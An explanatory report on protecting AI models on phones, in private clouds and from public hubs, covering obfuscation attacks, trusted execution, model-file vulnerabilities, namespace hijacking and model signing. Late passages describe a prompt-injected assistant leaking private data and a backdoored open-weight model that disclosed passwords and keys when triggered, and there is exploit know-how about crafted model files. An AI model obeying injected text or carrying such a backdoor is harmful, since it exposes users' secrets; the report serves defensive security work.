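Obfuscation makes a copied model hard to understand or reuse. A tool might rename the layers, add layers that do nothing, or replace the model file with program code that performs the same calculations. Authorisation ties a model to its app. In MMGuard, the model gives correct answers only with a key derived from the app's signature, and the app won't run a model whose hash has changed. Watermarking helps the owner prove theft but does not prevent it. The owner adjusts some weights so that the model gives unusual answers to a few secret inputs, and can later test a suspected copy with those inputs.

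| Protection | What it is meant to stop | Example of results and costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Reading a stored model | Pastuszak could not extract the key | The app must decrypt the model to run it |
| Obfuscation | Understanding or reusing a copy | DynaMO reduced the extraction of weights from 98.8% to 52.5%, but used 28.1% more memory | The disguised model must still produce the original answers |
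| Authorisation | Using a copy in another app, or running an altered model | MMGuard worked on 37 of 43 apps, but increased model start-up time by 50–69% | The device's owner can change the code that does the checking |
| Watermarking | Denying that a model is stolen | THEMIS marked models in 327 of 403 apps, but reduced accuracy by up to 12.76% | Converting the model or changing its outputs can hide the mark |

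The watermarking tool also shows how easily someone can alter a finished model. *THEMIS* (2025) describes how the tool makes read-only models writable and calculates new weights without training, and acknowledges that others could misuse this ability.

### A disguise that attackers keep removing

For language models, researchers have tried combining obfuscation with a small amount of protected hardware. This hardware disguises the weights and passes them to the phone's faster graphics processor, which does most of the multiplication. The protected hardware then corrects the results. An attacker who watches the graphics processor sees only disguised weights.

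The simplest disguises shuffle the lists of weights and multiply each by a secret number. An attack called ArrowMatch defeats them when the private model is an adapted version of a public one. It compares the directions of two lists a and b using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose the public model contains the list (3, 4) and the private one has changed it slightly to (3.2, 3.9). Multiplying the private list by 5 gives (16, 19.5), which looks very different, but its cosine similarity to the public list is still 0.999. Its cosine similarity to an unrelated public list, (4, −3), is only 0.04. The attacker can therefore match each disguised list to its public original and estimate the secret multiplier by comparing their magnitudes.

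A defence called ArrowCloak changes the directions by adding a hidden list, or mask. Adding (−6, 2) to the private list gives (−2.8, 5.9) and reduces the cosine to 0.47. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) shows how to break ArrowCloak, which Huang and colleagues had earlier included among current defences. All the lists share one mask, which leaves a pattern an attacker can exploit.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes an attack on this whole family of obfuscation methods and proposes two additions meant to stop it. The earlier defences failed quickly, so publishers should not rely on these additions until other researchers have tried to break them.

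### Most defences address theft

Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on attacks and defences for models that run on devices.

| Threat | Attack papers (of 17) | Defence papers (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft and other misuse of intellectual property | 4 | 27 |
| Inputs that fool the model | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of private data | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering with the model or its inputs | 2 | 3 |
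| Physical attacks, such as measuring timing | 2 | 3 |
| Draining the battery or slowing the device | 1 | 0 |

The zero for misleading inputs is partly due to the search method. The reviewers considered only papers with phrases such as "on-device inference" or "mobile AI", so they would have missed general research on making models harder to fool, much of which could also apply to phones. Even so, the table suggests that researchers have paid more attention to protecting publishers from their users than to protecting users from other people. The 27 papers on theft might not help with Apple's text filter, for example, because a spammer can fool it without stealing anything.

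### Designing for an attacker who owns the device

A publisher should assume that people will eventually read any weights it sends to the public. Encryption and obfuscation can make this slower and harder, but only one person has to succeed. The weights should therefore not reveal anything that has to stay secret, including private training data. Differential privacy, which Google uses for its keyboard models, helps protect the training data. If the model is too valuable to expose, the publisher needs to keep it on a server or in protected hardware.

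Other parties should not treat the output of a model on someone's device as proof. For example, if a bank's app checks a customer's face on the phone, a dishonest customer could alter the model, the app or the result. The bank would need a check on its own server, or reliable evidence of what software produced the result.

Checking the weights is still worthwhile, because most owners want their devices to work properly and need protection from malware and other people. These checks should cover downloaded and personalised models as well as built-in ones. They should also happen when the device uses a model, since an attacker could change the file after installation.

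Developers should test models against attackers who have a complete copy, because tests with a similar model can greatly underestimate the risk. They also need a way to replace a faulty model on every device that has it, which can be difficult for older devices. The software image for iOS 12.5.8 still contains five models in old formats, and Apple has retired some of them from its newer systems.

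## Protected execution on phones and in private clouds

A trusted execution environment keeps data hidden from whoever controls the rest of the machine. Google and Apple have both built AI systems around one. Google's on-device AI seal, announced in October 2026, protects personal data on an Android phone even if malware takes over the phone. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, protects prompts on a server from the people who run it, including Apple.

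### A vault inside the phone

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a hypervisor is the program that keeps virtual machines apart. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, can block Android itself from accessing a virtual machine's memory, so malware with full control of Android should be unable to read that memory.

In *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, Ang and Jiang (2026) describe AI seal as a single protected virtual machine that several services share, which saves memory and battery. It can hold models, a database of personal information, and assistants that use both. For example, an assistant could look up and summarise a week's appointments inside the virtual machine and pass only the summary back to Android.

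The database already works with AppSearch, Android's search library, but running models inside the vault depends on a planned connection to AICore, Android's service for on-device models. Until then, a model can presumably use the stored information only if some of it leaves the vault.

Code enters a protected virtual machine through a chain of measurements. According to aospbooks' *Virtualization*, an unofficial guide to Android's source code, the chain starts in the chip's read-only memory and covers everything involved in starting the virtual machine. In simplified form, each stage hashes the next one and derives a new secret for it:

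secretₙ₊₁ = KDF(secretₙ, H(stageₙ₊₁))

H is a hash function and KDF is a one-way function that produces keys. Altering one stage changes its secret and all later ones, so the altered software cannot pass as the original.

The chain also produces a second secret, which encrypts stored data. Google's open specification for these chains ties this secret to whoever signed the code rather than to the exact code, so that updates don't lock users out of their database. However, anyone who had the signing key could create a malicious version that opens the same data.

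Users still have to trust the chip, the phone's manufacturer, the hypervisor and the software inside the vault. There is strong evidence for trusting the hypervisor, pKVM. Google reports that it was the first software security system for mass-market electronics to reach SESIP Level 5, a certification that SecurityWeek describes as covering well-funded attackers who may have insider knowledge. The certification does not cover the database or the assistants.

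Malware in Android could still read emails and messages as they arrive and answers as they appear on the screen, so the vault mainly protects the archive built up over the years. Malware might also send the vault its own questions, which the controls on outgoing data would have to distinguish from the user's. Android can also stop running the virtual machine, so the design does not protect availability.

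Adding models will enlarge the vault's security boundary, because models run fastest on a phone's graphics or neural processor, and a vault that uses these processors has to protect the whole path to them. NCC Group found published attacks on such chips, ranging from side channels that leak data to malware that exploits their software.

### One request to Private Cloud Compute

Some requests need a larger model than a phone can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens to them:

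1. The phone attaches a single-use credential, which shows that it may use the service but not whose phone it is.
2. A load balancer suggests a small group of servers, called nodes. It knows which model the request needs, but not who sent it.
3. The phone checks each node's certificate and compares its attested software with a public log. Gboard's newer training system does a similar check before it uploads text.
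4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.
5. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The credential relies on a blind signature, which lets a server sign a number without seeing it. In RSA, a widely used signature system, the server has a public exponent e, a private exponent d and a public modulus n. All results are remainders after division by n. The phone chooses a token m and a random number r, and sends m × rᵉ. The server raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r, and the phone divides by r to get the signature mᵈ.

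For example, let n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2. The phone calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The server calculates 7⁷ and returns its remainder after division by 33, which is 28. The phone halves this to get 14. Anyone can check that 14³ divided by 33 leaves 5, the original token. The server handled only 7 and 28, so it cannot later connect the token to the phone. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

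Several features stop a node from keeping data. It has no remote login and no general-purpose logging, and only approved types of measurements can leave it. Each restart creates new random keys for the data volume and discards the old ones, so nobody can read anything a program wrote there by mistake.

Anonymous requests also make it hard to attack a particular person. Suppose there are 1,000 nodes and each phone encrypts its request for a random ten. An attacker who takes over one node could decrypt at most 1% of requests and could not choose whose. To have an even chance of being able to decrypt one person's next request, the attacker would need about 67 nodes. Apple expects an attack on that scale to be expensive and easy to notice.

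### How a public log exposes a secret change

Signatures alone would not protect users from Apple, or from someone who had stolen its signing key or forced Apple to use it. Such an attacker could sign a version of the server software that copies prompts and install it on a few nodes, and nobody outside would know that the version existed.

Phones refuse to send data to a node unless its software is listed in the log, so the special version would need a public entry. Apple has committed to publishing the software behind each entry within 90 days or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. Researchers could then find the code that copies prompts, or treat Apple's failure to publish the software as a warning.

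This works only if nobody can remove an entry later. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, like the one that seals an iPhone's system volume. In a log with 1,000 entries, ten hashes (320 bytes) are enough to prove that a particular version is listed. Another short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log, downloading each release and running it in a simulated node on a Mac.

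The log makes a secret change detectable, but it may not stop the change in time. A malicious version could run for weeks before outsiders received its code, and someone would then have to find the problem. The log must also be the same for phones and researchers. If one phone received a private copy with an extra entry, only a comparison with other copies would reveal the entry.

As with Gboard, the phone's own software does the checking, so a harmful update could disable it. A log of phone software would help, and Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* describes one that covers the company's Android apps released after 1 May 2026 and its separately updated system modules. It calls a signature "a certificate of origin" and a log entry "a certificate of intent", because an attacker with a stolen key can produce a signature without a log entry. Users and researchers can check their software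 against the log with published tools, whereas an iPhone automatically checks Private Cloud Compute's log before it sends a request.

### Who vouches for the machines

The log depends on accurate attestation. Someone with the right keys could falsely attest that a node is running a listed version when it is running another. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) praises much of the design but argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

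Apple tries to make it difficult for any small group of employees to cheat. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and several teams check it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the auditor Ernst & Young examines Apple's statement about its provisioning controls for the year to April 2026. These checks reduce the threat from a rogue employee, but users still have to trust Apple as a company.

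The newest part of the system relies less on a single company. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. For components there that could leak user data, attestation must trace back to at least two independent manufacturers, so no single manufacturer could forge it. A permanent ledger lists all the Google hardware in the system. Phones still accept only software that Apple has approved.

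Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies developed open-source software for the host machines, which outsiders can inspect. But Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, and promised research tools and access to live nodes in a research mode. Sullivan (2026) noted in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that outsiders would largely have to take Apple's word for the arrangement's security until they could inspect it.

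### Google's equivalent

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Google's own models. The service uses AMD's protected virtual machines and a hardened version of Google's AI chips, and relays run by other companies hide users' IP addresses. Google publishes hashes of the server programs in a ledger before the programs handle any requests.

The main difference is that the phone relies on Google to check the servers. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the phone encrypts its session to a built-in public key. Google's internal key service holds the matching private key and lets a server use it only if another internal service, Borg Prime, has approved the server's attestation. Their review, which Google commissioned from NCC Group, took 100 person-days and did not cover the AMD platform or the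 phone apps.

The reviewers concluded that the system protects users well against a malicious insider, but that Google as a whole could still expose their data, for example by making Borg Prime approve an altered server that copies every request. They considered this power unavoidable because a chip has to see the data it processes, and whoever builds the chip could add a way to leak it. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this but is still far too slow for AI. These limits explain why users must trust the chip's maker, but not why they must rely on Google to check the software. Apple's phones check it themselves, and Google has said it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

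The reviewers also found that the timing of traffic through the relay could sometimes identify a user, though they rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users at once makes it difficult to pick out one of them. The encryption does not hide message length, so an observer could probably distinguish a one-word answer from a long summary.

Developers can build the same kind of protection into their own services with software from Google Cloud.

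### When the customer owns the machine

Companies sometimes want to run another company's model on their own hardware, such as in a factory or hospital with an unreliable connection. The model's publisher then needs protection from the hardware's owner, who could otherwise copy the weights. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends releasing weights and keys only after the machine has provided evidence about its hardware and software.

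In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the publisher supplies an approved virtual machine and a policy for releasing the model's key, and the customer starts the virtual machine. A verifier then sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The virtual machine collects signed measurements of the processor, graphics processor and software, all bound to that nonce so the customer cannot replay measurements from before a change. If the measurements match the policy, a key service releases the key into protected memory, where the software decrypts the model.

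Microsoft suggests treating the key release as a lease that the machine has to keep renewing with fresh evidence. If a lease lasts 24 hours and someone tampers with the machine an hour after renewal, the machine could keep its access for another 23 hours, and ending the lease would not recover any weights already copied. A shorter lease reduces this window but makes the model stop sooner when the connection fails, so a machine that is often offline needs a local verifier. NVIDIA's design places the key service on the customer's premises, so that service needs protection from the customer too.

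The customer also needs protection, because the publisher's software will handle the customer's data. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* recommends that the two sides agree on signed files, measured software, permitted network connections and logging rules. Then neither side has to show the other all its source code, though sensitive uses may still call for a source review or an outside audit.

| System | What it protects | Who checks the software | Who could still defeat it |
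|---|---|---|---|
| Android AI seal | Personal data, from malware in Android | The phone's own start-up chain | The makers of the phone, chip and vault software |
| Private Cloud Compute | Prompts, from Apple and data-centre staff | The user's phone, against a public log | Apple, by certifying a fake node; on Google's hardware, it would need help from another manufacturer |
| Private AI Compute, as reviewed in 2025 | Prompts, from Google's staff | Google's internal services | Google as a whole |
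| Model on a customer's machine | Weights, from the customer | A verifier that follows the publisher's policy | A customer who can attack the hardware |

### Attacks on the hardware and the software

Protected hardware encrypts data before it reaches the memory chips. Many server processors produce the same encrypted output each time they store the same data at the same address, so someone watching the wires can recognise repeated data. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix exploited this in an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and other secret keys from AMD's protected virtual machines. The attacker needs physical access to the server and administrator rights.

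A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than one compromised server, because whoever has it can make unprotected machines appear protected. The researchers also used forged attestations to undermine NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors. Another attack from that autumn, Battering RAM, defeated Intel and AMD protections on servers with an older type of memory, using a $50 device placed between the processor and a memory module. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop this kind of physical attack.

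That reply is reasonable for a locked data centre with honest staff, but it is little help to a publisher whose customer owns the machine. Apple says it does not rely on these technologies alone and must also secure and publish the software outside the protected virtual machine. Its hardware ledger should also make a key stolen from a server outside the system useless, and the attacker would still lack a second manufacturer's attestation.

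Attackers can use software flaws to bypass the protection without breaking the hardware. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes such a flaw in the program that sets up Private Cloud Compute nodes when they start. An attacker who could supply a node's configuration could write files with full administrator rights, and then send records of the node's activity to an outside server. A check that might have prevented this was an empty function in the published code. Apple gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-20685 and paid the researcher $150,000.

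The flaw was in genuine software that Apple had published, so attestation did not reveal it. But the researcher found it with Apple's own research tools, and outsiders would have been much less likely to find it in a closed service.

### Protecting only part of a model

Trusted execution environments on phones and small devices often have little memory and no access to the graphics processor. Running a whole model inside one can be up to 50 times slower. Researchers have therefore tried protecting only some layers, such as the last few, and running the rest in ordinary memory.

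In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested several of these designs and found that attackers could still steal the models and infer facts about their training data. Most private models are adapted from public ones, so an attacker can use the public model to fill in much of what is hidden. The best place to divide a model also varied between models and datasets, so a publisher could not rely on a fixed rule.

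TEESlice separates the public and private weights before training. The public model stays unchanged in ordinary memory, and all the private training goes into small added parts inside the protected area. In its designers' tests, TEESlice was as secure as protecting the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier designs.

A similar approach for language models can keep the private part small. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. A common type of add-on for such a layer uses two tables of 4,096 × 16 weights each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.8% of the layer. This suits a publisher whose secret is the adaptation, but not one that wants to hide the whole model, because most of the weights remain readable.

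Protecting only part of a model mainly benefits the publisher. Qu and colleagues recovered most of a prompt from the activations between layers, so activations that pass through ordinary memory can expose the user's text unless the protected part disguises them first.

### What attestation can prove

Attestation only identifies a machine's software. Microsoft points out that an approved machine can still load a poisoned model or document, and recommends separate evidence of provenance, meaning where each file came from and how it was built. A trustworthy build system makes it harder to insert an altered file, but it can still package a model that learned something harmful from its training data.

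Hashes can cover weights as well as programs, and Apple uses the same integrity protection for both. But while researchers can read a program to find out what it does, nobody can reliably find a backdoor by reading billions of weights. Apple's simulated nodes also run demonstration models, so they are more useful for checking how the system handles data than for testing the models that answer users.

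Even a well-made model can do harm on a perfectly attested machine. Sullivan gives the example of an assistant that treats text in an email or web page as a command from its user. If it can also read private data and send messages, an attacker could use it to leak that data, and encryption would not help because the assistant has permission to use the data. Microsoft's remedy is to let the model only propose actions. A conventional program outside the model then checks each action against an approved list, limits how often it can happen, and provides any password or key it needs only after approval. A person or an independent safety mechanism should still have to approve anything irreversible.

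## Models downloaded from public hubs and by browsers

Many people run models that their device's maker has never checked. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and other people convert, compress and republish them. By the time a file reaches a personal computer, several strangers may have had a chance to alter it. Chrome, by contrast, installs and updates a model that Google has chosen, so its users depend on a single company.

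### From the maker to a personal computer

A company that releases an open-weight model usually uploads it to a model hub, a website that stores models for others to download. Hugging Face is the best-known hub, and others include Google's Kaggle and NVIDIA's NGC Catalog. Often one team trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third builds it into an application, and these teams may work for different companies (Google, 2025).

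Model files often change format between developer and user. Databricks' *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* explains that developers usually build a model in PyTorch or similar software and then convert it to GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers. Most people also want a compressed copy. A model with 8 billion weights is 16 GB at 16 bits per weight but only 4 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on many more laptops. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reports that compressed copies appear within days of each major release.

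The user then picks a copy by name in an app such as Ollama or LM Studio. The app passes the file to a runtime, the program that loads the weights and does the calculations. Both apps and hundreds of smaller projects use the open-source runtime llama.cpp.

| Step | Who could substitute or alter the model | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The maker's staff, or someone with the maker's password | A signature, if the thief has the password but not the signing key |
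| Storage | The hub's staff, or someone who breaks into the hub | A hash or signature that comes from the maker |
| Conversion and compression | Whoever does the conversion | Repeating the conversion and comparing the results |
| Download by name | Whoever owns the name now | The hash of the expected version |
| Loading | Malware on the computer | Checking the hash again before each use |

### Files that can attack the program that opens them

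Opening a model file can be dangerous even if nobody uses the model. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, a general-purpose Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add instructions to a genuine model that run a program of their choice as soon as the file is loaded, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

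Newer model formats hold only numbers and a description of them. The security blog Hive Security recommends safetensors, which by design cannot execute code, and advises extra scrutiny of any model that has no safetensors version. PyTorch can also be set to load only the weights from an older file.

GGUF is a data format too, but the program that reads it can still contain mistakes. The file's header gives the dimensions of each table of weights, and the runtime uses them to calculate how much memory to reserve. The runtime is written in C and C++, which do not automatically stop a program from writing past the end of that memory. If the runtime reserves too little, the excess data overwrites whatever comes next, which can let an attacker take control of the program.

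One common mistake is integer overflow. A program that stores sizes in 64 bits starts again from zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. In simplified form, for a table with dimensions n₁ and n₂ and b bytes per number, it calculates:

size = (n₁ × n₂ × b) mod 2⁶⁴

Here "mod" gives the remainder after division. If a file describes a table of 2⁶⁴ + 2²² bytes, or about 18 exabytes, the remainder after dividing by 2⁶⁴ is only 2²² bytes, or about 4 MB. The program accepts this size and continues, although no personal computer could store the full table. Intruder, a vulnerability database, lists a llama.cpp flaw in which a crafted file made the calculated size 4 MB instead of exabytes.

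These bugs keep coming back. Databricks described several in the GGUF reader in 2024. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) lists another, and the fix for that one missed some cases. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) explains that a crafted file could bypass the fix and write at least 528 bytes past the reserved memory. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* describes a bug in how llama.cpp handled a model's vocabulary. The code converted the length of each token to a smaller integer type before checking it, so a very large length could become negative and pass as short.

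Attackers can also use a crafted file to steal data. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* describes a flaw that made Ollama read past the end of a submitted file into its own memory, which could contain access keys and other users' conversations. Ollama then stored this data in a new model, which the attacker could make Ollama upload elsewhere. The attacker needed network access to Ollama, but the functions involved did not require a password.

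### Ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp

Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, presented ten more llama.cpp vulnerabilities at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in August 2026. The table lists each vulnerability's severity out of 10 and its status when the researchers last checked, in June 2026.

| Vulnerability | What an attacker needs | Severity | Fixed by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server keeps using a model it has unloaded (two entries) | Network access to a server that unloads idle models | 9.2 each | No |
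| Overflow when restoring a saved session | Permission to write to the folder of saved sessions | 9.2 | No |
| Memory leak when restoring a saved session | The same | 6.3 | Yes |
| Bad value for a text-generation setting | Network access to the server | 8.5 | No |
| Overflow when reserving memory for a batch | Control over the batch settings | 8.5 | No |
| Android: overflow when reserving memory | A malicious model file, or access from within the app | 8.5 | Yes |
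| Android: wrong method of releasing memory | A way to trigger the faulty release | 8.5 | Yes |
| Android: model memory released while in use | Influence over the app's inputs and timing | 7.3 | Partly |
| Android: crash when a model fails to load | A malicious or damaged model file | 6.8 | Yes |

Most of these have little to do with downloaded models. Only two of the official descriptions, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70638* (2026) and *CVE-2026-70639* (2026), mention a malicious model file as a means of attack, and both concern old sample code for Android. Someone who downloads models but never opens the runtime to a network is more exposed to the GGUF bugs described earlier than to these.

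The two server entries share one cause. An optional setting saves memory by unloading the model after a period without requests. If a request is still in progress at that moment, the server keeps using memory it has already freed, and an attacker may be able to fill that memory with their own data. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026) classes this as a way to run code remotely. The researchers did not run code on the server. They got their own data into the right place in about 1 in 100 attempts, and say that taking over the server would require further steps. On Android, they did run code of their choice, with all the app's permissions.

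At least one severity score looks too high. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b3978–b9058 Integer Underflow via DRY Sampler* (2026) describes a crash or distorted answers from the flaw in the text-generation setting, but the score is for a flaw that would also let an attacker read and change most of the program's data. In August 2026, notes from the US cybersecurity agency CISA on five of the ten vulnerabilities listed no known exploitation.

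The researchers began reporting the problems in July 2025, and the project closed several reports without a fix. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* partly explains this. Volunteers maintain the project, and they do not count flaws that only crash the server as vulnerabilities. They also advise against using the server on an untrusted network. In January 2026, one of the developers proposed narrowing the definition of a vulnerability (ngxson, 2026, *security*), and the project adopted the change the same day. The policy is a reasonable basis for rejecting reports of crashes, but it still covers the core library and most of the server, so it does not explain why the project left serious memory errors unfixed.

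A fix in llama.cpp reaches an app's users only once that app includes it. The project removed the old Android code in December 2025, but dozens of other projects had already copied it. Anyone who runs models locally therefore needs updates for the runtime as well as for the model. The llama.cpp project recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if an attacker uses a model file to take control of the program.

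### Names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's name and the model's name, as in "AIOrg/Translator_v1". If the author deletes their account, the author's name becomes available again. Anyone can then register it, recreate the model's page and upload different files. Every program that downloads the model by name will then receive those files.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways a model's name can come to point to a stranger's model. In the simpler case, the model disappears along with its author's account. Programs that depend on it stop working until someone takes over the name, so their owners have a chance to notice. In the other case, the model is transferred to a new owner, for example after one company buys another, and programs keep working because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name. If the old account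 is later closed and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes priority over the redirect, with no visible sign of the change.

The researchers tested this on two cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps. On each platform they found several models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. For each test, they registered one of these authors' names and uploaded a model containing a hidden program. When the platform deployed the model, the program gave them remote control of the environment running it. On Vertex AI this environment was a container with limited access. On Azure it had the permissions of the customer's deployment and could have been a first step into the rest of the account. Vertex AI marks such models with a green tick, which means only that Google has verified that the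 model will run there.

Saraf and Balassiano then searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to models with reusable names. An attacker could have targeted these projects, but Saraf and Balassiano do not report any criminal use of the method.

They told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. A daily scan could still miss an attacker who registers a name within hours of its deletion, because the author would appear to exist again by the next scan.

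Requesting a model by name alone normally fetches the latest version. Even if the name never changes hands, the files can change whenever the owner, or someone with the owner's password, uploads new ones. Developers can prevent this by also specifying a version's identifier, which is a hash of its files and history. The download then fails if an impostor has replaced the files. Companies can also keep their own copy of a version they have checked.

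A model fixed at one version does not receive corrections, so somebody has to check for new releases and review them. A model's hash also does not show whether a newer version exists, so protection against rollback and freeze attacks needs more than a fixed reference.

### How model signing works

A hash is only useful if the user gets the right one from somewhere trustworthy. Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others have developed a common way to sign models through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it in June 2025. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

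1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model and lists the results in a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry pairs a file's location with its hash.
2. The publisher signs the manifest.
3. The publisher uploads the signature together with the model.
4. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature and the identity of the signer.

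Suppose a model consists of four weight files, a settings file and a vocabulary file, 16 GB in all. The manifest contains six hashes of 32 bytes each, or 192 bytes plus the file names, and one signature covers all six files. If someone replaces only the vocabulary file, its hash no longer matches and the check fails.

OpenSSF allows publishers to sign with an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate, or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, publishers have no long-term key to store or lose. They log in with an existing account, such as a company email account, and the service issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and is valid for a few minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log.

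The user still has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the verification tool requires both the signer's claimed identity and the service that confirmed it. Without this check, an attacker could replace the model and sign the replacement under their own name. Checking the identity may not be enough if a company closes and its domain expires, because the domain's next owner could receive the company's email and might be able to sign as its former staff.

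Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all of its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF gives NGC and Kaggle as examples of hubs with built-in signing, but does not mention Hugging Face, where Saraf and Balassiano found the reusable names. A signed upload can also differ from the trained model if someone alters the files before the publisher signs them.

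### What a stranger's signature is worth

Compressing a model changes almost every byte of its weight files, so the maker's signature does not match the compressed copy. The person who compressed it can sign the new files, which lets users detect later changes by the hub or an impostor and recognise other work by the same person. This signature does not show that the copy was made from the model named on the page, or that compression was the only change. A long record of reliable copies gives a signer a reputation to lose, but anyone can easily create a new identity.

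Model makers can avoid the problem by publishing and signing compressed versions themselves. Alternatively, someone can check another person's compressed version by repeating the conversion from the signed original and comparing hashes. This works only if the conversion software always gives identical results and the person who made the compressed version has published the software version and settings. Some methods also use sample text to decide how to round the weights, so the checker needs the same text.

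### Checking origin before testing behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that use open-weight models. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the guidance on tampering. Companies should "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a signature to confirm that a file is the one its publisher released before testing how the model behaves. If there is no signature, they should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

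This order makes sense because test results apply only to the exact file that the company tested. Tests also cover a limited number of inputs. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open-weight model using public data and a rented graphics processor. When the model ran inside a coding assistant and received the trigger, it disclosed the project's passwords and keys. Testers who do not know the trigger would probably never see this behavior. Checking the original maker's signature would reveal that someone had altered the model after its release, but it would not detect a backdoor that was already there when the maker signed it.

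A model still needs to be tested after its origin has been checked. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safety behaviour without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. Even if everyone involved is honest, a company that tests the maker's version and then installs a compressed one has not tested the model it is using.

### The model inside Chrome

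Chrome's AI features run on Gemini Nano, a small model from Google, and users do not choose the model, hub or version. According to Google, the download usually begins when a website first uses one of these features, such as summarising text. Chrome then tests the computer's graphics processor and selects a variant with, for example, 4 billion or 2 billion weights. Some computers without a suitable graphics processor run the model on the main processor, and computers that do not meet the requirements receive no model. The download continues if the user closes the page, and resumes if the user closes the browser and reopens it within 30 days.

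When a new version of the main model comes out, Chrome keeps using the old one until the download finishes, then switches without a pause. The small add-on weights for particular tasks work with only one version of the model, so each new version needs a new set.

Users are not notified of any of this. A Google engineer told Ellis (2025) that web pages are deliberately prevented from seeing which version is installed, though people can look it up on an internal browser page. A developer whose website relies on the model therefore cannot require a version that has passed their tests, and the website cannot detect when the version changes. A program that downloads the latest version from a hub has the same problem.

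Removing Chrome's model used to be difficult. In October, vvanglro hulk (2025) complained in *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* that Chrome downloaded it again after they had switched off the related settings and deleted the folder. A Google engineer confirmed that there was no way to stop this. Google later said, in a statement quoted by SarkariForms, that in February it had begun adding a switch that removes the model and stops further downloads and updates. Chrome also removes the model if an employer's policy forbids it, or if the computer or its use of the model has not met Google's conditions for 30 days. Chrome then downloads it again only when a website next requests it.

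| | Model from a public hub | Chrome's built-in model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the version | The user, or whoever controls the name | Google |
| Who could substitute another model | The hub, the person who converted it, or a new owner of the name | Google, or someone who controls its update channel |
| Whether a developer can keep a tested version | Yes, with a hash or a private copy | No |
| How corrections arrive | Someone has to look for them | Automatically |
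| How to remove it | Delete the files | Turn off on-device AI in the settings |

TrendAI, which sells security products, objects in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that Chrome installs a 4.27 GB model without asking. It also objects that any website with an encrypted connection can then use the model without requesting consent or showing a visible sign, and with no limit on how often. Google's documentation supports the objection about installation, since visiting a website can be enough to start the download. In a statement reported in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, Google replies that the model detects scams and lets websites offer AI features without sending data to the cloud.

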